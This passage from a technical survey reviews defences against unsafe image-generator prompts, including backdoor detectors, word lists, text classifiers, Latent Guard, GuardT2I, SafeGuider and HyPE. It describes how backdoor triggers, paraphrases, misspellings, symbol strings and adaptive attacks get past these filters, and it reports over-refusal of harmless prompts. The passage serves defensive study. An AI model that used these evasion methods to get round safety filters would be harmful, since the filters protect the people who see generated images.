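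Changing the prompt's meaning lowered the attack's success rate more than changing its wording. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, leaving out the setting reduced the success rate to 17.8%, and leaving out the butterfly reduced it to 3%. Similar scenes, such as a dog chasing the butterfly, activated the backdoor 6.2% of the time. Defenders can't use this freely, because removing the butterfly also removes something the user asked for. PEPPER tries to change the meaning while keeping the picture, which might move the prompt outside the range of phrases that SemBD covers, but PEPPER's tests didn't include SemBD.

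SemBD directly tests detectors on paraphrased triggers. For each detector, the table gives the share of triggered paraphrases it flagged and the share of prompts it flagged on an untampered model. SemBD normally produces a scene with several subjects or objects, such as an astronaut riding a horse, so the last column gives the results when the attacker's picture has a single subject.

| Detector | SemBD paraphrases flagged | Prompts flagged on untampered model | SemBD with a single subject |
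|---|---|---|---|
| NaviT2I | 12.0% | 9.8% | 34.0% |
| UFID | 20.1% | 18.7% | 15.7% |
| T2IShield, Frobenius | 25.8% | 11.4% | 100% |
| T2IShield, covariance | 2.0% | 5.4% | 98.0% |

Three of the four detectors flagged the standard attack barely more often than ordinary prompts on a clean model, or even less often. T2IShield caught nearly all the paraphrases when the attacker's picture had a single subject, so rewording alone doesn't defeat it. Its success depends more on how the backdoor changes the attention maps.

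The papers on the other backdoors don't report how well detectors catch reworded triggers that still work, such as "pretty neko". T2IShield would probably miss this trigger, because it usually misses EvilEdit even with the original wording. NaviT2I looks for a single word with unusual influence, so it might do worse on the reworded trigger than on the original if the backdoor's effect is spread over several words.

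## Word lists and text classifiers for unsafe prompts

If nobody has tampered with the model, the danger comes from what the user requests. The simplest defence is to check the prompt and reject it if it contains a forbidden request. A word-list filter searches the prompt for particular terms, while a text classifier scores the whole prompt.

### How a word list works

A typical word filter has three steps:

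1. Software puts the prompt into a standard form, for example by changing capitals to lower case, removing punctuation and splitting the text into words.
2. It compares each word and short phrase with the entries on the list.
3. It blocks the prompt if it finds a match.

The check is almost instant, and the operator can see exactly which entry caused a refusal. Changing the policy only requires adding or deleting entries. But suppose the list contains the word "gun", because the operator doesn't want pictures of shootings:

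| Prompt | Result | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| a cowboy firing a gun | Blocked | Yes |
| a cowboy firing a revolver | Passes | No, the list lacks the synonym |
| a cowboy firing a gunn | Passes | No, the misspelling doesn't match |
| a glue gun on a workbench | Blocked | No, the picture would be harmless |

A longer list catches more synonyms but blocks more harmless prompts. Adding "shot" to the list, for example, would also block "a close-up shot of a daisy". If the filter looks for "gun" inside longer words, it catches "gunn" but also "begun". People can exploit these gaps by rewording their prompts, but a list also misses many unsafe requests that nobody tried to disguise.

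Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, had a language model rewrite news captions as sexual, violent, hateful or otherwise harmful scenes, with instructions to use explicit vocabulary and swear words. A public list of "not safe for work" (NSFW) terms matched only 68.6% of the resulting prompts. They used the list to measure profanity, but as a filter it would have missed nearly a third of these prompts.

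Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *OVERT*, studied the opposite error with 4,600 harmless prompts that look risky. One is a request for a tutorial on destroying infrastructure with fireworks in the video game Minecraft. DALL-E 3 and FLUX1.1-Pro refused it, while Imagen 3 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 accepted it. In a smaller set of 1,800 prompts, the web version of DALL-E 3 refused 88% of the harmless prompts about individual privacy, while its programming interface refused 7.5%.

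Cheng and colleagues suggest that some models rely heavily on sensitive keywords, whatever the context. Their tests can't confirm this, because the researchers saw only whether each service refused and had picked prompts that another model tended to reject. That selection also makes the refusal rates much higher than ordinary users would experience.

### T2I-RiskyPrompt: which content has telltale words

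In *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran the most detailed test of word lists. They collected 12,251 prompts from existing datasets and from GPT-4o, then had language models rewrite them more clearly. After removing near-duplicates, they generated pictures with Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, and people discarded any prompt whose pictures lacked the intended content. This left 6,432 prompts in 6 categories and 14 subcategories.

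To build the word lists, Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4o each prompt with its category and asked for representative keywords. They counted how often each keyword occurred in each subcategory and generally kept the 20 most frequent. For logos, cartoon characters and political figures, they listed every name that appeared in the prompts.

They then tested the lists on the same prompts. The table also shows how often Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced a risky picture with no filter, with the word lists, and with the NSFW Text Classifier, an open model trained on Reddit posts. All results are percentages.

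| Subcategory | List entries | Prompts the list detected | Risky, no filter | Risky, word list | Risky, text classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit pornography | 21 | 97.9 | 97.6 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| Borderline pornography | 20 | 98.5 | 92.3 | 1.1 | 7.3 |
| Weapons and conflicts | 20 | 89.4 | 84.6 | 22.2 | 11.0 |
| Bloody content | 20 | 98.2 | 67.6 | 11.6 | 26.1 |
| Terrifying content | 20 | 89.2 | 85.2 | 22.1 | 27.6 |
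| Other disturbing content | 20 | 79.4 | 78.9 | 29.4 | 39.3 |
| Drug crimes | 20 | 99.4 | 74.1 | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| Illegal trade | 20 | 97.7 | 52.6 | 1.9 | 23.9 |
| Theft and robbery | 20 | 92.4 | 72.7 | 5.3 | 9.0 |
| Other illegal content | 34 | 69.2 | 64.1 | 27.9 | 27.9 |
| Logos | 440 | 100 | 73.7 | 2.3 | 62.7 |
| Cartoon characters | 198 | 100 | 82.6 | 3.0 | 58.8 |
| Political figures | 202 | 99.8 | 91.4 | 17.8 | 30.7 |
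| Political metaphor | 27 | 90.3 | 88.6 | 18.9 | 17.0 |

On average, the lists detected 92.9% of the prompts. For bloody content and drug crimes, a single keyword was enough to detect about 90%. These subjects have a small, distinctive vocabulary that is hard to avoid when describing them plainly.

"Other illegal content" is the hardest subcategory because it includes unrelated activities such as poaching, forgery and hacking. Each has its own vocabulary, so no short word list covers them all. "Other disturbing content" is also difficult, since a picture can be unpleasant in many ways.

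In contrast, twenty names cover only a small part of the logos or politicians in the dataset, while a complete list of the names finds nearly every prompt. Zhang and colleagues took the names from the prompts they were testing, so the perfect scores for logos and cartoon characters are unsurprising. Prompts naming a new politician or cartoon character would get through until someone added the name to the list.

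The text classifier did badly on logos and cartoon characters for a related reason. It was trained to recognise indecent language, and a request to draw a company's logo contains none.

The other detection rates are also higher than an operator should expect, partly because Zhang and colleagues instructed the language model that rewrote the prompts to emphasise each prompt's category. One of the most frequent keywords for political metaphor was "political metaphor", a phrase few users would write when asking for a picture.

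Zhang and colleagues also didn't test any harmless prompts, so their "accuracy" is recall, and a filter that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Several entries would cause false alarms: "clown" is on the list for terrifying content, "bag" for illegal trade and "power" for political metaphor. The cartoon list includes "Aurora", the princess in *Sleeping Beauty*, so a filter that ignores capitals would block a prompt for an aurora over a fjord.

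The results are also inconsistent. A prompt can't produce a risky picture if the filter blocks it, so the share of risky pictures shouldn't exceed the share of prompts the list misses. For political figures, the list missed 0.2% of prompts, yet 17.8% led to risky pictures. Bloody content shows a similar gap. The two tests may have used different matching rules or versions of the list. In a smaller run with 50 prompts per subcategory, only about 2% of prompts passed the word list and produced a risky picture, which fits the detection rates much better.

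### Five filters on the same prompts

Zhang and colleagues compared the word list and the text classifier with two filters that check the finished picture, and with a combination of all four. They generated two pictures per prompt and counted the prompt as risky if either picture showed the forbidden content. A small vision-language model judged the pictures using a description of what to look for, and was right about 92% of the time.

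| Filter | What it checks | Prompts that led to a risky picture |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 79.0% |
| Word list | Prompt | 11.9% |
| NSFW Text Classifier | Prompt | 24.7% |
| NSFW image detector | Picture | 66.2% |
| Q16 | Picture | 51.0% |
| All four together | Both | 9.0% |

The figure for the text classifier is the average of its 14 results. Zhang and colleagues give 17.0%, which looks like a copying error because it is the classifier's result for political metaphor alone.

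The image detector was good at recognising pornography but had almost no effect on most other content. For explicit prompts, it cut the share of risky pictures from 97.6% to 17.2%. Q16 was better at recognising blood, weapons and drugs but let most pornography through. Neither was designed to detect copyrighted characters or logos.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that risks are generally easier to identify in prompts than in pictures, because text tends to express them through specific words. Their word list is weak evidence for this, since they built it from the test prompts. The text classifier had no such advantage and still did better than either image filter. But the test included no harmless prompts, so some of the classifier's success could come from flagging prompts too readily.

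### How a text classifier learns a score

A text classifier learns from prompts that people or software have labelled safe or unsafe. It usually starts from a language model pretrained on large amounts of text. That model turns the prompt into a vector that reflects how its words relate to one another, and a final layer converts the vector into a probability, *p*, that the prompt is unsafe.

During training, the software repeatedly adjusts the classifier to reduce its average loss, a penalty for wrong answers. The loss is −ln *p* for an unsafe prompt and −ln(1 − *p*) for a safe one, where *p* is the classifier's probability that the prompt is unsafe. For an unsafe prompt, the loss is 0.11 if *p* is 0.9 and 2.30 if *p* is 0.1.

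With suitable examples, the classifier can learn that "gun" means something different after "glue" than after "firing a". It can also recognise words that never appeared in its labelled prompts, because its general training taught it which words have similar meanings. But its mistakes are harder to correct than those of a word list, where the operator can delete an entry. With a classifier, the operator has to change the threshold, which affects every prompt, or retrain the model.

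### DiffGuard

*DiffGuard* (2024) presents a classifier built specifically for image prompts by a team that included students at CentraleSupélec, a French engineering school. The team collected about 250,000 prompts from several sources and trained versions of the classifier based on the language models RoBERTa, DistilBERT and DistilRoBERTa. The two "Distil" models are compressed versions of BERT and RoBERTa that run faster.

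The team used a weighted loss, which counts errors on one class more heavily than errors on the other. If unsafe prompts had a weight of 2, the loss of 2.30 in the earlier example would become 4.60. This helps when one class has fewer examples, because the model could otherwise get a low average loss by predicting the larger class too often.

The team also released a small version for English text, based on DistilBERT and with about 60 million parameters. According to the model card for *distilbert nsfw text classifier* on Hugging Face, it was trained on 190,000 labelled texts and reached 0.95 in both accuracy and F1 score.

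*DiffGuard* reports that its classifier beats the best existing filters by over 14%. This gain is relative, so 14% would raise a score of 0.80 to about 0.91, or 11 percentage points. More importantly, all four of the existing filters check pictures instead of prompts. If a prompt labelled unsafe produces a harmless picture, an image filter is right to let it pass, but a test based on prompt labels would count that as an error.

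The comparison therefore supports adding a prompt check to a generator that only has an image filter. It doesn't show that DiffGuard is better than other text classifiers or a good word list. The 0.95 scores presumably come from prompts similar to the training data, and a classifier may do much worse on prompts from other sources.

### The usual baselines

Papers on newer detectors, including Qi and colleagues' work on SafeGuider, often refer to the NSFW Text Classifier and to commercial moderation services. The classifier is a version of DistilRoBERTa trained on 14,317 Reddit posts, according to Hugging Face's *Fine-tuned DistilRoBERTa-base for NSFW Classification*. Those posts are not image prompts, and the "not safe for work" label also covers text that is merely unprofessional. In the model card's example, an insult about public humiliation gets an NSFW score of 0.999, although it describes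 nothing indecent to draw.

Commercial services also cover general text. *Naïve Exposure of Generative AI Capabilities Undermines Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes two of them. OpenAI's service returns a yes-or-no flag and a score for each category of harm. Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety rates severity from 0 to 7, where 0 means no detectable risk.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing It Before It Happens*, tested several of these tools on 647 prompts from I2P, a widely used collection of unsafe image prompts, and 647 harmless captions from MS-COCO. Nobody had reworded the I2P prompts to avoid detection. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

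| Tool | Accuracy | AUC | False positive rate at 95% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW Text Classifier | 58.8% | 58.7% | 90.7% |
| Detoxify | 50.5% | 56.6% | 98.3% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 57.5% | 88.9% | 44.5% |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 57.0% | 53.4% | 99.5% |
| Aliyun Text Moderation | 52.8% | 52.8% | 100% |

OpenAI's service ranked the prompts far better than its accuracy of 57.5% suggests, so its standard threshold is evidently too high for this material. If it flagged none of the harmless captions, that accuracy means it caught only 15% of the unsafe prompts. An operator could set a lower threshold on the category scores, but catching 95% of the I2P prompts would mean blocking 44.5% of the harmless captions.

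Its accuracy also varied by subject and was 70% for violence but only 50% for hate, even though its scores separated hateful from harmless prompts fairly well, with an AUC of 87.5%. Aliyun's AUC is the same as its accuracy, probably because Yang and colleagues had only its yes-or-no decisions.

Detoxify was trained to find toxic comments, which helps explain its poor result, since a prompt can describe a gruesome scene in polite language. When Giakoumoglou and colleagues had the language model Qwen2.5 write harmful prompts, Detoxify gave them an average toxicity score of 29%. A general-purpose classifier used to detect violence gave the same prompts 79%.

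The I2P prompts may account for part of the low scores. Zhang and colleagues ran prompts from several collections through eight generators, and automatic detectors rated only 32% of the pictures from I2P prompts as risky, compared with 74% for T2I-RiskyPrompt. Many I2P prompts may therefore not ask for anything plainly forbidden, so a text filter that lets them pass isn't always making a mistake. This may also be why the NSFW Text Classifier looks useful in one paper and little better than guessing in the other.

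### The same prompt in different generators

A text filter classifies a prompt the same way whichever model generates the image, but the chance of getting a risky image can vary widely between models. In the T2I-RiskyPrompt tests, the explicit pornography prompts produced risky images 97.6% of the time with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 20.8% with PixArt. PixArt's images often didn't match the explicit wording, so Zhang and colleagues suspected that its developers had suppressed such content inside the model.

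Giakoumoglou and colleagues found similar differences when people judged 50 pictures per generator for each type of prompt. The sexual prompts produced sexually explicit pictures 32% of the time with Stable Diffusion XL and 66% with FLUX.1-dev. For self-harm, the rates ranged from 4% to 60%. Even the harmless, unaltered news captions produced pictures with harmful stereotypes about 3% of the time.

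An operator may want to refuse an explicit request even if the generator would probably fail to draw it. But the operator can't tell from the text alone how much harm a missed prompt would do. Latent Guard and SafeGuider check the text embedding, which gives a slightly better indication, but they also decide before image generation begins.

The risk from missed prompts can grow when an operator upgrades the generator and keeps the old filter. Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced risky pictures for 52.6% of the illegal trade prompts, while Stable Diffusion 3 did so for 91.6%. Zhang and colleagues attribute such increases to the fact that newer models follow instructions better, including instructions on how to arrange several people and objects in a scene.

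## Finding unsafe concepts in the text encoder's output

Because the image generator works from the text embedding, two prompts that produce the same picture should have similar embeddings, even if their wording is very different. A detector that examines the embedding could therefore recognise "a cowboy firing a revolver" as a shooting even if its list contains only the word "gun". It could also catch a prompt in which an attacker has replaced an unsafe word with a meaningless string of characters. A word list would miss this prompt, but the attack works only if the embedding still carries the unsafe meaning.

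Measuring the distance between embeddings isn't enough to identify unsafe prompts. "A man gets murdered" and "a man gets kissed" share most of their words, so their embeddings are close even though only one describes violence. When Liu and colleagues compared the CLIP embeddings of prompts with those of forbidden concepts, the AUC was 69.7% for prompts that named the concept and 58.7% for prompts that used a synonym. An embedding can also be close to both safe and unsafe concepts, or to neither (*PurifyGen*, 2025). Latent Guard, GuardT2I and SafeGuider therefore each add a component trained to pick out the unsafe meaning.

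### Latent Guard: comparing the prompt with a list of concepts

Latent Guard, which Liu and colleagues presented at the European Conference on Computer Vision in 2024, keeps the idea of a list. The operator supplies forbidden concepts, such as "murder", and the detector looks for their meaning instead of their spelling:

1. The generator's own text encoder converts the prompt and each concept into embeddings. Its weights stay frozen.
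2. A trained mapping layer weighs the prompt's tokens by their relevance to the concept and combines them into one vector, *h*ₚ.
3. A simpler layer converts the concept into another vector, *h*꜀.
4. The detector blocks the prompt if the distance between the two vectors is below a threshold for any concept on the list.

The mapping layer uses the image generator's cross-attention formula, but takes its queries from the concept's tokens instead of the image positions, so the same prompt gets a different vector for each concept. For the concept "murder" and the prompt "a man gets murdered", most of the attention weight should go to "murdered". The distance in the last step is one minus the cosine similarity of *h*꜀ and *h*ₚ.

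The layer learns from sets of three: a concept, an unsafe prompt that contains it, and a harmless version of that prompt. Training pulls the concept towards its unsafe prompt and pushes it away from other prompts. For one concept, this contrastive loss has the standard form

loss = −ln [exp(*s*⁺/τ) / (exp(*s*⁺/τ) + Σ exp(*s*⁻/τ))]

Here *s*⁺ is the concept's similarity to its own unsafe prompt, each *s*⁻ is its similarity to a wrong prompt, and τ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. Suppose "murder" has a similarity of 0.8 to "a man gets murdered" and 0.6 to "a man gets kissed", with no other prompts and τ = 0.1. The loss is about 0.13. If training lowers the second similarity to 0.2, the loss falls to about 0.002. Liu and colleagues trained on 64 concepts at a time, which gives each concept 127 wrong prompts.

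To forbid a new concept, such as the name of a newly elected president, the operator runs it through the encoder and stores the resulting vector, without retraining the mapping layer. With 578 concepts on the list, the check added about a millisecond to ordinary text encoding. Training took about half an hour on one Nvidia 3090 processor.

### Results on CoPro

Liu and colleagues built a dataset, CoPro, with 723 harmful concepts and 226,104 prompts. The language model Mixtral 8x7B wrote captions that contained each concept's exact word, then rewrote them without the harmful content. The researchers trained Latent Guard on 578 of the concepts and kept the other 145 for validation and testing.

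The unsafe test prompts come in three versions. Explicit prompts contain the concept's exact word, synonym prompts replace it with a related term, and adversarial prompts replace it with a string of tokens optimised to keep the embedding close to the original. The table gives accuracy in per cent, where guessing would give 50%.

| Detector | Trained concepts: explicit | Synonym | Adversarial | New concepts: explicit | Synonym | Adversarial |
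|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 80.5 | 54.9 | 58.7 | 89.5 | 48.2 | 49.4 |
| CLIP similarity | 62.8 | 55.7 | 50.4 | 67.2 | 57.2 | 53.3 |
| Language model | 74.7 | 76.4 | 86.7 | 74.6 | 75.7 | 86.2 |
| Latent Guard | 86.8 | 82.8 | 82.9 | 86.7 | 82.4 | 81.9 |

The new concepts were absent from training, but Liu and colleagues put them on the list for the test, so the synonym columns are the better test of unlisted words. On synonyms, Latent Guard lost only about four percentage points, while the word list fell to roughly chance.

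The word list was a weak baseline, however, because it matched its entries even inside longer words. It should have caught nearly every explicit prompt, and if it did, its 80.5% accuracy on the trained concepts means it also blocked about 39% of the harmless prompts. A list that matched only whole words would probably have done better on explicit prompts, though not on synonyms.

The language model, a general one with 7 billion parameters, took 0.38 seconds per prompt. It beat Latent Guard on adversarial prompts, which it recognised more reliably than explicit ones, perhaps because a string of gibberish looks suspicious.

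Another experiment tested concepts that were actually missing from the list. With only a tenth of the entries left, accuracy on explicit prompts fell from 86.7% to 62.0% for new concepts, but only from 86.8% to 81.0% for concepts used in training. The mapping layer had evidently learned something about the training concepts that didn't depend on the list. If an operator deletes one of them from the list to permit it, Latent Guard may still block it.

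Including the harmless versions of the prompts in training raised the AUC on synonyms for trained concepts from 60.7% to 91.4%. But the harmless prompts may also have made the test too easy. Liu and colleagues told the language model to turn each unsafe caption into "a very positive statement", which made them unusually cheerful, while real users also ask for gloomy or tense pictures that break no rules.

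Latent Guard did worse on prompts from other sources. Its accuracy was 79.4% on the Unsafe Diffusion collection and 70.1% on a mixture of I2P prompts and MS-COCO captions, even though Liu and colleagues adjusted the threshold for each. When Li and colleagues later compared detectors at a 5% false positive rate, its average recall was 40% to 43%, depending on the generator. *Harnessing Hyperbolic Geometry for Harmful Prompt Detection and Sanitization* (Maljkovic, Briglia and colleagues, 2026) found that Latent Guard flagged 16% of ordinary MS-COCO captions and caught 52% of the unsafe prompts in ViSU, a collection of matched safe and unsafe captions. Both groups were testing rival detectors, but both found that Latent Guard misses about half of unsafe prompts or more in many realistic tests.

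### GuardT2I: turning the embedding back into text

*GuardT2I* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) translates the text encoder's embedding of a prompt into a readable sentence, which software or a person can then check. If a meaningless string makes the text encoder produce the embedding of an unsafe request, the translation should reveal that request.

A language model writes the sentence from the embedding, without seeing the prompt. GuardT2I then searches the sentence for 25 forbidden words and measures how similar the sentence is to the original prompt. The language model reproduced the prompt "A white teddy bear wearing a birthday hat." exactly, giving a similarity of 1.00. The unsafe prompts that Yang and colleagues show as examples had similarities between 0.01 and 0.37, because the sentences written from their embeddings were far more explicit than the prompts.

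To train the language model, Yang and colleagues used 10 million image captions. The model learned to reproduce each caption from its embedding, *e*, by minimising

loss = −Σ ln *p*(*y*ₜ | *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁, *e*)

where *y*ₜ is the caption's token at position *t*. The captions had not been filtered, so the model learned unsafe vocabulary too, but nobody had to label any of them as safe or unsafe. The check takes about 0.06 seconds and can run while the generator is working, so a harmless request isn't delayed.

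Across six collections of unsafe prompts, GuardT2I's average AUC was 96.8%, compared with about 91% for OpenAI's moderation service and 73% for the NSFW Text Classifier. When set to catch 95% of the unsafe prompts, GuardT2I also flagged an average of 19% of harmless ones, with rates from under 1% on one collection to 42% on another.

Most of this performance comes from the similarity check. On four of the collections, that check alone had an average AUC of 94.6%, compared with 59.7% for the 25-word filter and 95.6% for both together. So GuardT2I mainly detects prompts that the language model cannot reproduce. This helps it catch disguised requests, but the language model may reproduce a plainly worded unsafe prompt almost exactly, and the prompt would then pass unless it contained one of the 25 words. Yang and colleagues describe one failure in which GuardT2I passed a prompt for a fake picture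 of Donald Trump. It also raised false alarms over rare terms that the language model couldn't reproduce.

Both problems appear serious in later tests. Maljkovic and colleagues found that GuardT2I caught only 9% of NSFW56k, a collection of software-written prompts describing unsafe images. Qi and colleagues, who developed SafeGuider, found that GuardT2I refused 48% of MS-COCO captions and 73% of captions from another collection. These false positive rates are so much higher than those first reported that Qi's group may have set up the detector differently.

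Yang and colleagues also tested an adaptive attacker with full knowledge of GuardT2I. The attacker's prompt must carry an unsafe meaning in its embedding and also resemble the translation of that embedding, and these demands conflict. As the attack put more weight on evasion, the share of prompts that passed rose from 33% to 71%, but the share of passing prompts that produced unsafe pictures fell from 36% to 13%. The overall success rate peaked at 16%, or 24% when the attacker spent twice as long on each prompt.

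### SafeGuider: reading the end marker

SafeGuider, which Qi and colleagues presented at the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security in 2025, uses only one of the 77 rows in the text embedding, the row for the end marker. DAA also tracks this marker because it summarises all the words before it. A search in December 2026 found no public description of SafeRay, a detector with a similar name.

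Qi and colleagues compared the end marker's embedding for harmless prompts and two kinds of attack. Word-substitution attacks replace explicit terms with euphemisms or indirect descriptions, while symbol-injection attacks add strings that mean nothing to a reader. The researchers measured how much each attack's embeddings differed from those of harmless prompts using maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero when two groups have the same distribution. The result was 0.50 for word substitution and 0.99 for symbol injection, so natural-sounding rewordings seem harder to separate from harmless prompts than gibberish is.

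The detector is a three-layer neural network that converts the marker's 768 numbers into a safety score between 0 and 1. Scores of 0.5 or less count as unsafe. Qi and colleagues trained and tested it on embeddings from 9,275 harmless captions, 8,585 word-substitution prompts from the META collection, and 2,000 symbol-injection prompts from the attack MMA-Diffusion, using about 80% for training. Training uses the same loss as an ordinary text classifier but averages it separately over harmless and unsafe prompts, which gives the two groups equal weight despite their different sizes.

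An operator can refuse a flagged prompt or let SafeGuider try to repair it:

1. The software removes each token in turn and measures how the safety score changes.
2. It ranks the tokens by their effect on the score.
3. It tries removing different combinations, keeping the six most promising versions at each stage.
4. It looks for a version with a safety score of at least 0.8 whose end marker still has a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 to the original.

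For a prompt about a knight covered in blood beside a lake, the search might remove the blood and keep the knight and the lake. The generator then draws a picture from the new embedding.

### SafeGuider's results

The table shows the percentage of sexually explicit prompts that got past each detector and the percentage of harmless MS-COCO captions that each one flagged. SafeGuider's training data included other prompts from META and MMA-Diffusion but none from the remaining collections. I2P and SneakyPrompt use word substitution, while Ring-A-Bell and P4D use symbol injection.

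| Detector | META | MMA-Diffusion | I2P | SneakyPrompt | Ring-A-Bell | P4D | Harmless captions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 96.87 | 30.34 | 91.00 | 33.00 | 25.93 | 70.18 | 1.00 |
| Azure | 83.02 | 15.45 | 82.00 | 19.00 | 2.06 | 35.32 | 0.15 |
| AWS Comprehend | 86.00 | 13.00 | 85.00 | 24.00 | 25.00 | 63.00 | 1.25 |
| NSFW Text Classifier | 37.88 | 3.37 | 25.00 | 6.67 | 1.65 | 14.68 | 35.13 |
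| GuardT2I | 26.33 | 17.70 | 25.46 | 6.50 | 0.82 | 11.01 | 47.66 |
| SafeGuider | 2.05 | 1.12 | 5.48 | 2.78 | 0.01 | 0.46 | 0.15 |

Attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.4 succeeded against SafeGuider at most 5.48% of the time. That highest rate was on the I2P prompt collection, where the other text filters let through 25% to 91%. With the newer generator FLUX.1, the rate on I2P was 6.44%. For violence, hate speech and other unsafe subjects, SafeGuider's rates were 1.40% or less.

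For these filters, an "attack success" is a prompt that passes, whether or not it produces an unsafe picture. Qi and colleagues also tested generators modified to suppress unsafe content, but for those they counted unsafe pictures, so the rates aren't directly comparable. The commercial services' poor results depend partly on their standard thresholds. In the tests of ordinary text filters, OpenAI's threshold was already too high for I2P prompts.

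The results on new collections are encouraging, because *AEIOU* (2024) warns that a detector that resists one family of attacks may fail against another. But SafeGuider was trained on both word substitution and symbol injection, so the attacks in the new collections weren't entirely new to it. As far as the comparison shows, none of the rival detectors had trained on similar prompts. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of SafeGuider's advantage comes from reading the embedding and how much from its training data.

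SafeGuider may also have learned to recognise a style of writing. Its harmless examples are photo captions, including some with sensitive words, such as "nude" for the colour of a dress. Many of its unsafe examples were written for image generators and contain artists' names and terms such as "digital illustration". SafeGuider flagged 98.6% of the I2P prompts on subjects other than sex, but the T2I-RiskyPrompt tests suggested that many I2P prompts don't lead to risky pictures, so some of these refusals may have been unnecessary. A test on harmless prompts by real users of image generators would show whether the false positive rate is really as low as 0.15%.

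Repairing a prompt is less safe than refusing it. On I2P, the search removed 83% of the nudity that an automatic detector found in the original generator's pictures. It removed 82% to 93% on the other five sexual collections, and 93% to 96% of other harmful content. The search raised the average time per prompt from 65 to 77 seconds.

An adaptive attacker made little progress. On P4D prompts, the share that both passed the detector and produced an unsafe picture rose from 0.46% to 1.84% at most. When the attack focused only on evasion, 7.34% of prompts passed, but only 13% of those still produced unsafe pictures. Qi and colleagues also replaced the end marker's embedding with one from a harmless prompt. This fooled the detector, which doesn't use the other 76 rows, but no written prompt would produce such a mixture. The weakness would matter if a service let users submit embeddings directly.

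SafeGuider needs a detector suited to each text encoder. FLUX.1 uses T5 as well as CLIP, so Qi and colleagues had to retrain the detector for T5. *InGuard* applies the same general idea to newer generators, including Qwen-Image-2512 and FLUX.2-klein, by training a classifier on those generators' embeddings.

### Hyperbolic geometry: learning only what is harmless

The detectors described so far learn from unsafe prompts or unfiltered captions. Maljkovic and colleagues' detector, HyPE, learns the range of harmless prompts and flags anything outside it. In principle, it could catch a kind of unsafe request that nobody had thought to include in the training data.

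HyPE places prompts in hyperbolic space, where the available room grows much faster with distance from the centre than in ordinary space. This makes it easier to represent hierarchies, in which each general idea branches into many specific ones. The text encoder, HySAC, puts harmless prompts near the centre and unsafe ones farther out. HyPE learns a single number, the radius *R* of the harmless region, by minimising

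½*R*² + (1/*n*ν) Σ max(0, *d*ᵢ − *R*)

Here *n* is the number of harmless training prompts and *d*ᵢ is the distance of prompt *i* from the centre. The first term favours a small radius, the second penalises harmless prompts left outside, and ν controls the balance between them. At the best radius, the share of training prompts outside is about ν*R*, so with ν = 0.0325 and a radius of 1 it would be about 3%.

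HyPE uses only the distance from the centre, so it cannot distinguish violence from nudity. It also depends indirectly on unsafe examples, because it uses HySAC, which other researchers had trained on pairs of safe and unsafe images and captions.

The table compares HyPE with three other detectors in Maljkovic and colleagues' tests. The first five rows give F1 scores and the rest give the share of prompts classified correctly, all as percentages.

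| Test | NSFW Text Classifier | Latent Guard | GuardT2I | HyPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViSU | 75 | 63 | 59 | 98 |
| MMA-Diffusion, plain requests | 75 | 88 | 72 | 95 |
| SneakyPrompt, plain requests | 78 | 57 | 66 | 78 |
| MMA-Diffusion, disguised | 76 | 86 | 19 | 96 |
| ViSU, disguised | 64 | 27 | 53 | 80 |
| Selected I2P prompts (all unsafe) | 65 | 35 | 26 | 66 |
| NSFW56k (all unsafe) | 95 | 52 | 9 | 99 |
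| MS-COCO captions (all harmless) | 61 | 84 | 77 | 99 |

HyPE had the best or joint best result in every row. Its score on ViSU is probably inflated, because it learned its radius from harmless prompts in the same collection. On the plain SneakyPrompt requests, its precision was 68% and its recall 93%. With equal numbers of safe and unsafe prompts, this means it wrongly flagged about 44% of the harmless ones. The harmless prompts closely resembled the unsafe requests. One, for example, was for a woman in red lingerie dancing with a man.

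Prompts in other languages caused a similar problem. HyPE still caught 84% to 90% of unsafe ViSU prompts after machine translation into Spanish, French or Italian, far more than Latent Guard did. But its precision fell from 98% to between 73% and 78%, which means its false positive rate rose from about 2% to between 24% and 33%. A detector that flags unfamiliar prompts as unsafe tends to block harmless prompts in languages it wasn't trained on.

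It's unclear how much the hyperbolic geometry contributes. Maljkovic and colleagues tried the same method with ordinary CLIP embeddings and reported a precision of 8%, a recall of 96% and an F1 score of 66%. Those figures can't all be right, since the first two would give an F1 of 15%. A precision of 50% would fit, and would mean that the CLIP version flagged almost everything. Even with correct figures, the comparison wouldn't isolate the effect of the geometry, because HySAC also differs from CLIP in its safety training.

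HyPE comes with a repair method, HyPS, that identifies the words responsible for a refusal and replaces them, for instance changing "naked" to "clothed". When HyPS used antonyms and a language model, HyPE accepted 65% of the repaired prompts. Deleting the words instead raised this to 85% but lost more of the original meaning.

Maljkovic and colleagues also tested paraphrases, using software that queried each detector to find wordings it would accept. At the milder of two settings, 27% of the NSFW56k prompts got past HyPE, compared with 82% for the NSFW Text Classifier and 94% for Latent Guard. On the selected I2P prompts, the rates were 51%, 72% and 95%. These rates count accepted prompts rather than unsafe pictures, and some paraphrases may have lost their unsafe meaning. Still, Latent Guard did much worse here than on CoPro's synonyms, where most of the sentence stayed the same and nobody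 was searching for wordings that would pass.

An attacker who knew HyPE's radius did even better, reducing recall on ViSU from 99% to 35% at a middle setting and to 12% at the strongest. Maljkovic and colleagues argue that prompts that evade detection this way lose most of their harmful meaning, as Yang and colleagues and Qi and colleagues found for their own detectors. The evidence from Maljkovic and colleagues is weaker because they show example images but don't count how many of these prompts still produced unsafe images.

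## Reading safety signals during the first denoising steps

A detector that checks only the prompt or its embedding gives the same answer for every picture the prompt could produce. But the generator starts each picture from different noise, determined by a number called the random seed, so the same prompt can produce a safe picture with one seed and an unsafe picture with another. Some detectors therefore let the generator run for several steps and check the image while it forms.

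### How much the seed matters

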